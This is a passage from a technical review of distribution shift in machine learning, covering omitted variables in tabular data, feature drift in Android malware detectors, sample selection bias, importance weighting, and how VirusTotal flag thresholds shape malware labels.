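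They illustrate the last case with simulated data in which y rises with x inside every environment. The hidden variable makes average y lower in environments where average x is higher, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Three methods designed for use in new environments made a similar error. Adding summary statistics for x in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the upward slope, and adding a measured variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further. Developers who cannot record the hidden variable may therefore still benefit from using a proxy for it.

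### Evidence from tabular data

A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, whereas a row of census data lists a few facts about someone's life. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, therefore expected changes in p(y|x) to be more common in tables than in images. They trained 22 kinds of model on census and traffic data and tested them in other places or years. They then estimated how much of each drop in accuracy came from a change in p(y|x) and how much from a change in p(x). These are the six natural shifts that they chose to illustrate the range:

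| Prediction task | Training data → test data | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of drop from a changed input–label relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi journey | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
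| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The broader count covers 169 pairs of training and test data with drops of more than 8 points. The introduction attributes 80% of these drops mainly to changes in p(y|x), while the results section gives 87.2%. The study also gives 169 as the total number of pairs in the selected settings, so it is unclear which pairs the percentages are based on. Changes in p(y|x) are the main cause in this collection by either figure. An expanded version of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that these changes are the most common.

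Liu and colleagues suspected that missing variables were behind the shift, and they tested this in one case. The income model did worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Because such jobs depend on communication, they added each person's English proficiency from the census records. The drop in performance between California and Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where some other difference from California presumably matters more. An added variable can help only if its distribution differs between the two places, so no single variable protects a model everywhere.

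*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) appears to point to a different cause, a change in the distribution of labels, p(y). It compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. The best ordinary model lost between 1.25 and 34.5 points of accuracy, and the loss grew with the change in p(y). Accuracy on the original distribution and the change in p(y) together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new distribution.

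The two findings are compatible because Gardner and colleagues count any change in p(y) as label shift, whether or not p(x|y) stays the same. In the income example, the loss of fluent speakers lowers both p(y|x) and the overall share of high earners, p(y). A change in p(y) can therefore be a sign of a missing variable, which would help explain why the methods designed for label shift did not close the gap.

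The studies also differ on whether the model that is most accurate on the training distribution is also most accurate on shifted data. TableShift reports a strong linear relation between the two accuracies, with a correlation of 0.81. Liu and colleagues found a weak relation wherever changes in p(y|x) dominated. TableShift's correlation pools 15 tasks, so some of it may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others on both kinds of data. The plots by Liu and colleagues are more relevant to a developer choosing among models for one task, and they give little reason to trust a ranking based on the training distribution.

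### Can a language model supply what is missing?

Developers often cannot collect the missing variable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested whether a large language model's general knowledge could compensate for its absence. They wrote each census row as text, giving the name and value of every feature, and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from the embedding. Their three tasks, each covering every ordered pair of 51 parts of the United States, gave 7,650 shifts between places.

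The main measure was how often a method came first, counting only shifts where the best method led by more than one point. Networks trained on embeddings came first in 85% of these shifts for income, 78% for change of address and 45% for public health insurance. After further training on 32 labelled people from the new place, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%. Even the networks without this further training relied on another 32 labelled people from the new place to choose their settings, so none of these results shows how well embeddings work without local labels.

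Over the 500 largest changes in p(y|x) for each task, embeddings raised the macro-averaged F1 score by an average of 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for change of address, but lowered it for insurance. The baseline was the same type of network on the original columns. The 32 labels then added an average of 5.4 points for insurance, compared with 1.2 over all 2,550 shifts in that task.

The omitted-variable formula helps explain this pattern. An embedding computed from a row contains no fact about the person that the row lacks. Two graduates who differ only in their English receive the same embedding, so p(y=1) for that embedding still falls from 0.50 to 0.26. But the embedding may arrange the recorded facts so that a network can learn the new relation from a few examples.

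Zeng and colleagues also added text from Wikipedia about each state's economy, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They trained each network on data from a single state, so this text was identical in every training row. The training data therefore contained no evidence of how predictions should vary with the text.

### Exact names and broader groups in Android malware

Designers of malware detectors choose between features that become outdated quickly and features that leave out detail. Android apps call the operating system's functions through its application programming interface (API), and a detector can use the names of these functions as features. New Android releases retire some functions, and malware writers switch to the replacements. A detector that has learned only the old name will then miss the behaviour, even though the behaviour itself hasn't changed.

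*MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that replaces the exact names of calls with broader groups. It can represent a call to getMessage() by its class (java.lang.Throwable), package (java.lang) or family (java). About 44,000 apps contained more than 10 million distinct calls, which abstraction reduced to 5,973 possible classes, 340 packages or 11 families. The detector then estimates how often a call from one group follows a call from another, and uses these probabilities as features.

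To separate the effect of grouping from that of order, Onwuzurike and colleagues also built a version that only counts how often each group occurs. Its F1 score was 0.81 one year after training and 0.76 after two. DroidAPIMiner, an earlier system that counts exact calls, scored 0.46 and 0.42. Most of the difference probably comes from the grouping, although the two systems also differ in other ways. The version that records the order of calls scored 0.87 and 0.75, so order helped after one year but not after two.

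Grouping can hide differences between malicious and benign apps, as another invented example shows. Suppose 60% of malicious apps and 5% of benign ones call an old function for recording sound, and all of them move to a new function in the same package. The old function no longer appears in either class, so it becomes useless as a feature, while the package still appears in 60% of the malware. But if half of all benign apps use harmless functions from that package, its presence is only weak evidence of malware. The count-based version of MaMaDroid failed in this way when benign apps made the same grouped calls at least as often as malware did.

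*TIF* (2025) defines a feature as stable if the share of apps containing it stays close to its share in training, and as discriminative if it separates malware from benign apps within a period. Exact names tend to be more discriminative than families but less stable. Later systems are designed to work at a level in between. *MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including APIGraph, that group functions by meaning, so that a new function can join an existing group.

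Another option is to change the kind of evidence used. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 858,859 apps by the strings in its files, by its behaviour in a test environment and by the graph of which functions call which. On apps from the training period, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, reached F1 scores of 91.6 with strings and 91.5 with graphs. On apps from much later years, it scored 35.7 with strings, 29.8 with graphs and 25.3 with observed behaviour. The best combination reached 47.9, which somewhat overstates the benefit of combining because it is the best of several attempts. The experiment does not establish which description lasts longest, because scores varied by around 20 points between test periods and a simple neural network did better with observed behaviour than with strings.

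### Vocabularies and cut-offs

Many Android detectors represent an app as a list of 1s and 0s that records which strings it contains, such as permissions, function names and web addresses. Because new strings keep appearing, developers fix a vocabulary from the training data and usually discard its rare entries. Kamol and colleagues built theirs from apps from 2013 and removed every string with a variance below 0.001, which cut the number of features from 501,525 to 2,390. A string that occurs in a share q of apps has variance q(1−q), so this rule removes strings found in fewer than about one app in 1,000.

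A string used by one small malware family in 2013 would fall below that limit. If the family later spreads, the discarded string corresponds to z. Apps that differ only in this string have the same feature vector, and the probability that an app with this vector is malicious rises. If the detector had kept the string, the only shift would be in how often the string occurs.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much a fixed vocabulary misses in 224,965 apps from Google Play. Of the distinct strings in their test period, 85% had never occurred in the training year, 2021. Most of what the vocabulary missed was not new, however, because the cut-off had already excluded most of each app's strings in the training year. A typical vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of 28% of an app's strings that year and 27% in the test period.

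One of their comparisons changes only the vocabulary. A text encoder turned each string into numbers, and a neural network used them to classify each app, with 400 newly labelled apps a month for updates. The detector's F1 score was 42.9 with the 10,000 chosen strings and 48.1 with every string. The encoder does not explain the gain, because on the 10,000 strings the same design scored higher, at 45.7, with simple present-or-absent inputs. Three other encoders, all older than the apps, scored between 48.1 and 49.1 with every string, so the result does not depend on an encoder that had seen the later strings in training.

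A related design, in which adding strings to an app can never lower its score, did as well with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 as with an unlimited one (38.6 against 38.4). For that design at least, keeping more of the strings seen in training helped as much as reading new ones. Results for one representation may not hold for another, so *DRMD* (2025) tests a detector on two: a large set of strings and a compact set limited to permissions, intent actions (the operations an app can request or respond to) and sensitive API calls.

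### Making the features match

Instead of choosing features by hand, developers can train a model to find features that have the same distribution in both domains, the source where they have labels and the target where they usually don't. The idea rests on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), which in simplified form is

target error ≤ source error + d + λ.

The term d is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers of the kind in use, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of that kind can achieve. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, but *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that λ cannot be computed in practice because it involves target labels.

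The bound suggests keeping the source error low while learning features that have the same distribution in both domains, which makes d small. A common technique trains a second network to identify which domain an input came from using its features, and adjusts the features until the network no longer can. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) calls learning such domain-invariant representations the dominant approach to domain adaptation.

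Matching can raise the error when class frequencies differ. Suppose half the source items are positive but only 10% of the target items are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them gives a positive answer equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore labels 50% of target items positive and is wrong on at least 40% of them. In general, for two classes,

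source error + target error ≥ |p_source(y=1) − p_target(y=1)|.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound of this kind for every method that learns invariant representations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such methods are fundamentally flawed when the class frequencies differ.

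Matching inputs also fails when p(y|x) changes. If the two regions in the income example have the same share of graduates, their inputs match and d is zero, yet p(y=1|x=1) is 0.50 in one and 0.26 in the other. This difference contributes to λ but not to d. Discarding information to reduce d can also increase λ. In the extreme case, a feature with the same value for everyone makes d zero but gives no information about y. MaMaDroid's 11 families involve a milder form of this trade-off.

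Methods based on generalized label shift handle differing class frequencies by matching the features within each class and reweighting the source classes. In the example above, each positive source item would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each negative one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so that the weighted source is also 10% positive. This approach needs an estimate of the target's class frequencies, and it assumes that some learned features have the same distribution within each class in both domains. If a missing variable has changed how those features relate to the label, reweighting the classes does not restore the relation.

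Researchers also disagree about whether to remove unstable features or add more. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, argues that p(y|x) may be stable only for a subset of the inputs, and that a model should rely on that subset and ignore incidental correlations. Reddy and colleagues reply that stable relations alone are not enough when a variable is hidden, because a feature with an unstable relation to the label may be the only proxy for that variable. They cite a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 tabular datasets, in which models using every available feature outperformed models restricted to plausible causes of the label on both old and new distributions.

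For tabular data, measured results support adding information. TableShift tested several methods that look for features or relations common to all the training domains. Some robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data, but they lost accuracy on the old data, and none consistently beat ordinary models. These methods did not use inputs from the target, so the test does not cover matching that uses target data.

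In malware detection, Herzog and colleagues compared an existing neural network with a version trained by TIF's method to favour features that stay informative over time. The F1 score rose from 37.5 to 39.6. Letting the detector read every string raised the score of a different network by five points, more than twice as much.

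## Selection: which cases get into the training set

A training set can include every feature a model needs and still contain the wrong mix of cases. Records of a treatment's side effects cover only the patients whose doctors prescribed it, and records of animal sightings cover accessible regions better than remote ones. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives both as examples of sample selection bias, a problem economists had long studied under that name.

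### Four ways of choosing cases

Let s = 1 for a case that enters the training set and s = 0 for a case that does not. In deployment the model meets cases from p(x,y), but it learns only from those with s = 1. By Bayes' rule,

p_train(x,y) = p(x,y|s=1) = p(s=1|x,y) p(x,y) / p(s=1).

The divisor p(s=1) is the share of all cases that enter the training set, and it makes the training probabilities add up to 1. Storkey's chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues leaves it out, as do Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Zadrozny includes it, and so does *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008).

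The effect of selection depends on what influences s. In an invented population of 2,000 cases, split equally between groups A and B, 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B are positive.

| Cases kept | s depends on | A: positive / negative | B: positive / negative | Positive rate in A, B | B's share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | – | 100 / 900 | 400 / 600 | 0.10, 0.40 | 40% |
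| Half of all cases, at random | nothing | 50 / 450 | 200 / 300 | 0.10, 0.40 | 40% |
| All of A, a quarter of B | x | 100 / 900 | 100 / 150 | 0.10, 0.40 | 14% |
| All positives, a quarter of negatives | y | 100 / 225 | 400 / 150 | 0.31, 0.73 | 40% |
| All but three-quarters of B's negatives | x and y | 100 / 900 | 400 / 150 | 0.10, 0.73 | 14% |

Keeping a random half of the cases shrinks the sample but causes no shift. If entry depends only on the group, and group B enters less often, B is underrepresented in the sample but the rate of positives within each group is still right, so this is covariate shift. If entry depends only on the label, and positives enter more often, the rate of positives rises in both groups. This is prior shift, because the split between groups among positives, and among negatives, doesn't change.

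If entry into the training set depends on both the input and the label, any part of the distribution can change. Discarding most of B's negatives raises B's positive rate to 0.73 and cuts B's share of all negatives from 40% to 14%. So p(x|negative) differs between training and deployment, although the population has not changed. Someone comparing the two datasets could easily mistake this for a change in the negatives themselves.

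Writers disagree about which of these situations to call selection bias. Zadrozny uses the term for selection on x, and Storkey uses it only for selection that depends on y. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates selection bias with a classifier trained on photographs that has to recognise objects in paintings. The formula covers that example only if the deployment population also includes photographs, because selection can only remove cases from a population.

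Zadrozny considers selection on x the most important situation for classifiers. To make it hold, developers must include in x every variable that guided the selection. In the treatment example, these are the facts that doctors considered when prescribing, even those with no direct influence on side effects. If developers omit a variable that affects both selection and the label, s depends on y even among cases with the same recorded x.

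### Importance weighting

When s depends only on x, developers can correct the sample by giving each case the weight

w(x) = p(s=1) / p(s=1|x).

Multiplying p_train(x,y) by this weight gives back p(x,y), so the average weighted loss in the sample has the same expected value as the ordinary loss in the population.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases in A and 20% in B, so it errs on 12.5% of the population. The sample with all of A and a quarter of B contains 50 errors from each group among 1,250 cases, an error rate of 8%. Since p(s=1) is 0.625, the weights are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the weighted error is (0.625 × 50 + 2.5 × 50) / 1,250 = 12.5%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the shorter weight 1/p(s=1|x), which would give 20%. Models are still ranked correctly with this weight, because it inflates every estimate by the same factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of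 the number of cases removes the inflation.

Developers seldom know p(s=1|x), but if they have the inputs of the cases left out of the training set, they can estimate it by training a second classifier to predict s from x. This requires no labels for y. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that common methods such as naive Bayes push them towards 0 or 1. For a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression, Cortes and colleagues proved that replacing the exact weights with estimated ones changes the model's error by at most a constant times the distance between the two sets of weights. The constant shrinks as developers penalise complex models more heavily.

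Even with exact weights, reweighting gives imprecise estimates when some kinds of case are rare in the sample. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 cases, and the sample contains all of those from A but only 10 from B. Each sampled case from B must then count 100 times as much as one from A. By a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case, these 1,010 cases carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones. Liu and Ziebart (2014) found in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that reweighting produces large estimation errors when selection is strong and data are limited.

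A common compromise raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, each case from B counts 10 times as much as one from A and the effective sample size rises to 605, but B has only 9% of the total weight instead of half. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best degree of correction depends on things developers don't know, including the noise in the labels and how poorly the model's form fits the true relationship. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes the weights from a learned summary of the inputs. This gives a lower expected error in large samples if the summary keeps what matters for the label and further conditions hold.

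### When the label affects selection

When selection depends only on the label y, developers can correct for it by weighting each class by w(y) = p(s=1)/p(s=1|y), which equals p(y)/p_train(y). If the sample keeps every positive but only a quarter of the negatives, each negative gets four times the weight of a positive, which restores the classes to their population proportions. To compute the weights, developers need to know either the selection rule or how common each class is in the population.

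When selection depends on both x and y by an unknown rule, unlabelled inputs are not enough to correct the sample. In the sample that lacks most of B's negatives, an analyst who knows everyone's group can see that 550 of B's 1,000 cases entered, and might weight each of them by 1/0.55. That restores B to its proper size but implies that B has 727 positives instead of 400.

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method for this situation. As Moreno-Torres and colleagues present it, the method uses two linear equations:

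outcome: y = β₁x₁ + u₁

selection: a case enters if β₂x₂ + u₂ > 0.

The terms u₁ and u₂ stand for unrecorded influences, which may be correlated. For example, if y is a wage, known only for people with jobs, an unrecorded trait such as persistence may raise both the wage and the chance of having a job.

Heckman's method first fits the selection equation to all cases, including those with no known outcome. Each selected case then gets a value λ = φ(β₂x₂)/Φ(β₂x₂), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For someone with an 84% chance of entering, λ is 0.29. For someone with a 16% chance it is 1.53, because a person who entered despite a low chance probably has a high u₂. The second step regresses y on x₁ and λ among the selected cases. The λ term accounts for the part of u₁ that is correlated with u₂, so β₁ describes the whole population.

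The method assumes that both equations are linear and that u₁ and u₂ follow a joint normal distribution. In practice, x₂ should also include a strong predictor of selection that is absent from x₁. Without one, λ may be almost a linear combination of the features already in the regression, making it impossible to separate λ's effect from theirs. Zadrozny and Elkan extended the idea to other classifiers by feeding the predicted chance of selection into the model for y. Moreno-Torres and colleagues report that this extension worked in a real application but has no theoretical guarantee.

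Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the term "covariate shift", suggests in the closing chapter of the 2009 book that analysts may have to give up unbiased estimates and instead study how sensitive their conclusions are to departures from random selection. This more modest aim is safer when they cannot check how u₁ and u₂ are related.

### Rejected loan applicants

A lender keeps every application but observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. The credit industry calls attempts to draw conclusions about the rejected applicants "reject inference".

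If acceptance depended only on recorded facts and chance, importance weighting would correct for the selection. But loan officers may also have relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews. In that case, accepted applicants probably repay more often than rejected ones with identical records, and selection depends on repayment (y) as well as on the recorded facts (x).

Weighting fails under a strict rule, such as rejecting everyone with a credit score below 600. For those applicants, p(s=1|x) = 0, so the weight 1/p(s=1|x) is undefined, and the training set contains no such cases to weight. The lender's data would be the same whether 10% or 40% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the lender cannot use those data to tell which is true.

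*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies weights that have no upper limit, as happens when p(s=1|x) comes arbitrarily close to zero, but the probability must still be above zero. Where it is zero, Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention treating the data as selected on both x and y, which allows Heckman's method or a similar one. The estimates for rejected applicants then rest on the assumed equations, with no repayment records to test them. A lender could get those records by accepting a random 5% of applicants below the threshold, though this would lead to additional defaults. Of 1,000 such applicants, it would observe about 50, each with a weight 20 times that of an applicant it was certain to accept.

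### Rebalancing on purpose

Developers who want to predict rare events often discard much of the common class, because a representative dataset with enough rare cases would be too large to process. Storkey treats this as selection with a known rule, which makes it easy to undo. If developers kept every positive and a share r of the negatives, a predicted probability q corresponds in the original population to

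p = rq / (rq + 1 − q).

With r = 0.25, the formula converts the rates of 0.31 and 0.73 back to 0.10 and 0.40. It also accounts for the drop in the malware detector's share of correct alarms, from 66.7% in testing to 15.4% in service. If its developers raised the share of malicious items from 1% to 10% by discarding benign ones, they kept a fraction r = 0.091 of the benign items, and the formula converts 0.667 to 0.154.

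Storkey observes that many practitioners skip this conversion, sometimes because the classifier seems to work better without it. In doing so, they implicitly decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. With r = 0.25, a classifier that flags every case with q above 0.5 flags cases whose true probability exceeds 0.2, which is the right threshold if missing a positive is four times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who convert the probabilities first can set the threshold based on how bad each error actually is.

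Developers can repeat rare cases or give them more weight instead of discarding common ones. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares these two options for models that handle several languages. One public collection of web text contains 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili. A common sampling rule draws each language in proportion to its size raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 5, English is about five times as likely to be drawn as Swahili, instead of 2,733 times.

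Li and colleagues proved that repeating rare examples and giving them more weight are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small batches, where weighting makes the steps more erratic because rare examples appear seldom but count heavily. Repetition made translation models learn faster, but the models also began to memorise the few texts available in the smaller language. Li and colleagues therefore oversampled small languages in the first half of training and returned to natural proportions in the second. Compared with using natural proportions throughout, this raised scores for small languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and lowered those for large languages by 0.2.

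### Does a good model need correction?

The sample with all of A and a quarter of B illustrates Storkey's point that a sufficiently flexible model needs no correction for covariate shift. A model with a separate rate for each group learns 0.10 and 0.40 with or without weights. A model with a single rate for everyone cannot represent the difference between the groups, so weights change the rate it learns from 0.16 to the population's 0.25.

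*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems in which the model class contains the true model, ordinary unweighted fitting performs within a constant factor of the best possible method. It also needs less data than weighted fitting.

Zadrozny's experiments partly fit this picture. In census data on income, she made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. As this biased training set grew, the harm to logistic regression shrank, but the harm to a support vector machine that tolerates some training errors did not. Naive Bayes, which wrongly assumes that features are independent within each class, got worse as the set grew. However, her general claim that selection on x does not affect logistic regression in large samples holds only if the logistic curve has the right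 shape.

Defenders of weighting answer that models are rarely correct. Shimodaira agrees that analysts should forget about covariate shift when the model is correct, but says that in his field, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, the models are always considerably wrong. Masashi Sugiyama argues that using a very flexible model does not solve the problem, because its predictions vary too much from one sample to another. Developers have to compare simpler and more complex models, and ordinary cross-validation misjudges the simpler ones under covariate shift. They therefore need weights to choose a model, even if the one they choose needs none. Arthur Gretton, another contributor to the book, reports that in experiments with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighting made little difference and did not always help. It helped more when researchers deliberately used a simple model,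 for instance to keep it interpretable.

These positions differ more about how often developers have a correct model than about the mathematics. Sugiyama's argument seems to apply most widely, since it holds for anyone who must choose between models. Shai Ben-David points out in the same chapter that flexibility also has a limit. If the training and deployment inputs never overlap, a rule that labels every training input 1 and every deployment input 0 satisfies the definition of covariate shift, but no model could learn it from the training data.

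### Weights in large neural networks

Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit almost any training set, so Storkey's argument suggests that importance weights should matter little to them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights often do matter little, though for a different reason. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. The same happened when they made 5% of the labels wrong.

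A network that classifies every training case correctly has no errors left to trade off. Further training with the usual cross-entropy loss mainly makes it more confident. For linear networks, earlier theory shows that the boundary between the classes then approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on the positions of the training cases, not their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of why the effect of weighting fades.

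The effect of weighting cases can take a long time to fade. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the predictions of strongly weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle. Weighting can therefore still affect a network trained for the usual number of passes, but how much depends on when training stops. Penalizing large parameters also preserved some of the effect, and discarding cases from one class had a clear and lasting effect.

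Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function instead of the network's size. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident, but weights kept their influence with a loss that falls more slowly, as a polynomial. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early benefit of weighting with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. An unweighted network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at about step 183, while a weighted one had improved on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same solution.

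Many developers avoid the difficulty by keeping a trained network fixed and refitting only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weighting works for this layer, but that equal error rates for both classes require larger weights than usual. When 20% of cases are positive, the usual weight is 80/20 = 4. With five training cases for every input to the last layer, their formula gives a weight of 7. With 2.5 or fewer cases per input, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. The formula assumes bell-shaped class distributions and a squared loss, but in tests on photographs smaller samples also needed larger weights.

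Most of this evidence concerns class weights, so it is of little use in judging corrections for selection on x. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports one direct test, a small student-style project whose three experiments gave similar accuracies, possibly because the data were unsuitable. The fading affects only training. Weights used to estimate a finished network's error work as they would for any other model, if the test sample includes every kind of case the network will be used on.

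## Human decisions in gathering and labelling data

People usually determine the probability, in the selection formula, that a case enters the training set. They decide where to look for cases, which to discard as unclear, whom to ask for labels and where to draw the lines between classes. Each decision can distort a different part of p(x,y).

| Decision | Example | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
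| Where to look | Benign apps from one app store, malicious apps from another | How the members of each class look, since each class carries marks of its source |
| What to discard as unclear | Apps that only a few antivirus programs flag | How the members of each class look, since the hardest cases are missing, and how common each class is |
| Whom to ask for labels | Antivirus programs, paid online workers or experts | The probability of each label given the input |
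| Where to draw the line | Whether intrusive advertising makes an app malicious | The probability of each label given the input, and with it how common each class is |

### Labels from a count of scanners

VirusTotal is an online service that runs a submitted file through about 60 to 70 antivirus scanners and reports which of them flag it. It gives no overall verdict, and researchers cannot analyse thousands of Android apps by hand, so they count the flags and apply their own threshold. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) lists several thresholds used in earlier research: at least one scanner, at least four, at least half of all scanners, or at least two of ten scanners that the researchers trusted. An app with five flags out of 60 is labelled malicious under the first two rules and benign under the third.

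The number of scanners that flag an app also changes over time. Suppose three scanners flag an app today and eight flag it in six months. With a threshold of four, a researcher who downloads the report today labels the app benign, while one who downloads it in six months labels it malicious. The label y has changed even though the file x has not.

These changes do most harm to labels for new malware. Suppose a new family contains 1,000 malicious apps with similar features, and 300 of them have four or more flags at first, rising to 900 six months later. In the early data, an app with these features is labelled malicious with probability 0.3, so a detector trained on that data learns to classify the family as benign. On a test set labelled at the same time, this classification would count as correct for 700 of the 1,000 apps, although it is wrong for all of them. Someone comparing the early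 and late data would see a large change in p(y|x) and might conclude that attackers had changed their methods.

Salem and colleagues found a real case in a public dataset called Piggybacking. Their detector classified a loan calculator as benign because it shared its code with another app that the dataset listed as benign. VirusTotal's reports from 2013 showed 14 flags for the loan calculator and none for the other app. The team had both apps rescanned in 2018, and each received 17 flags. The second app was adware, so the detector had correctly treated the two as alike. Six months later the counts had fallen to 11 and 10.

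The number of scanners that flag an app can fall because VirusTotal changes which scanners it includes in a report. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, followed 100 apps from 2019 that he had analysed by hand. Between late September and early November 2019, one malicious app went from five flags to three and another from six to one, mainly because the reports no longer included three scanners that had flagged both. A threshold of four flags then identified six of the ten malicious apps instead of eight. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The drop comes from only two apps, so its size is uncertain, but its cause is clear from the reports.

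Some scanners on VirusTotal are also unsuitable for Android. Salem and colleagues found that VirusTotal's version of BitDefender appeared to be an old Windows edition. It detected none of the ten malicious apps they sampled, whereas the Google Play version detected seven. They also could not find a fixed set of reliable scanners. Only five scanners were at least 90% correct on all four malware-containing datasets they compared.

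Salem and colleagues built *Maat*, a system that learns a labelling rule from the scan reports of apps whose class is already known. It first identifies scanners that were usually correct and seldom changed their verdicts. It then trains a random forest on those scanners' verdicts and on details such as the age of the report and the permissions the app requests. A second version uses the verdicts of all scanners. They report that the learned rules labelled apps more consistently than fixed thresholds did, and that detectors trained on these labels performed better on new apps.

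The malicious apps used to train *Maat* came from a collection in which at least half the scanners had flagged each app, and no scanner had ever flagged the benign ones. The training data therefore started out with only clear cases, while researchers most need help with the unclear ones. The two hand-labelled test sets are a fairer check, but they contain only 34 malicious apps in total.

### Which threshold, and what happens to the rest

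Later datasets apply different rules. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes 1.34 million apps, compares versions of the dataset with thresholds from one to eight. It recommends four because a standard classifier performed best overall at that threshold. This is weak evidence that four gives the most accurate labels, because a classifier can also score well when the labels are merely easy to reproduce. *LAMDA* (2025) also uses four, as a compromise between accurate labels and having enough malware left to study.

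Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, recommend a threshold of two scanners for labelling an app as malware. They point out that researchers usually discard apps flagged by at least one scanner but fewer than the threshold, so the threshold also determines which apps stay in the dataset. In AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, a threshold of four removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one scanner flags.

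Leaving out apps with fewer than four flags could inflate a detector's measured recall. If all the flagged apps are malicious, and a detector finds 95% of those with four or more flags but only 50% of the others, its recall is 95% on a dataset without the others. On all the flagged apps, its recall is roughly 70% (0.44 × 95% + 0.56 × 50%). The true difference would be smaller if many of the low counts are false alarms, and some are. Salem noticed that one scanner flagged any app built with App Inventor, a tool for people who don't program.

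To measure the effect, Chow and colleagues rebuilt two published datasets with different thresholds. On APIGraph, which originally had a threshold of 15, a detector called HCC had an F1 score of 0.84 over the whole test period. It scored 0.83 with a threshold of four and 0.77 with a threshold of two. The scores differed more in the last 18 months, at 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. The high threshold had thus hidden part of the detector's decline over time.

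On the other dataset, Transcendent, changing the threshold made no statistically significant difference. Detectors generally score much higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent, even for apps from the same years. Lowering APIGraph's threshold to four, the threshold Transcendent uses, hardly changed HCC's score, so most of that gap must have another cause.

Discarding unclear apps is a mistake that removes difficult members from the malicious class and so changes p(x|y). Calling them benign is a different mistake, which puts wrong labels on inputs that stay in the data and so changes p(y|x). A deployed detector also receives uncertain cases, and Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, say that researchers must not remove them from the test data, although they accept cleaning up uncertain labels in training data.

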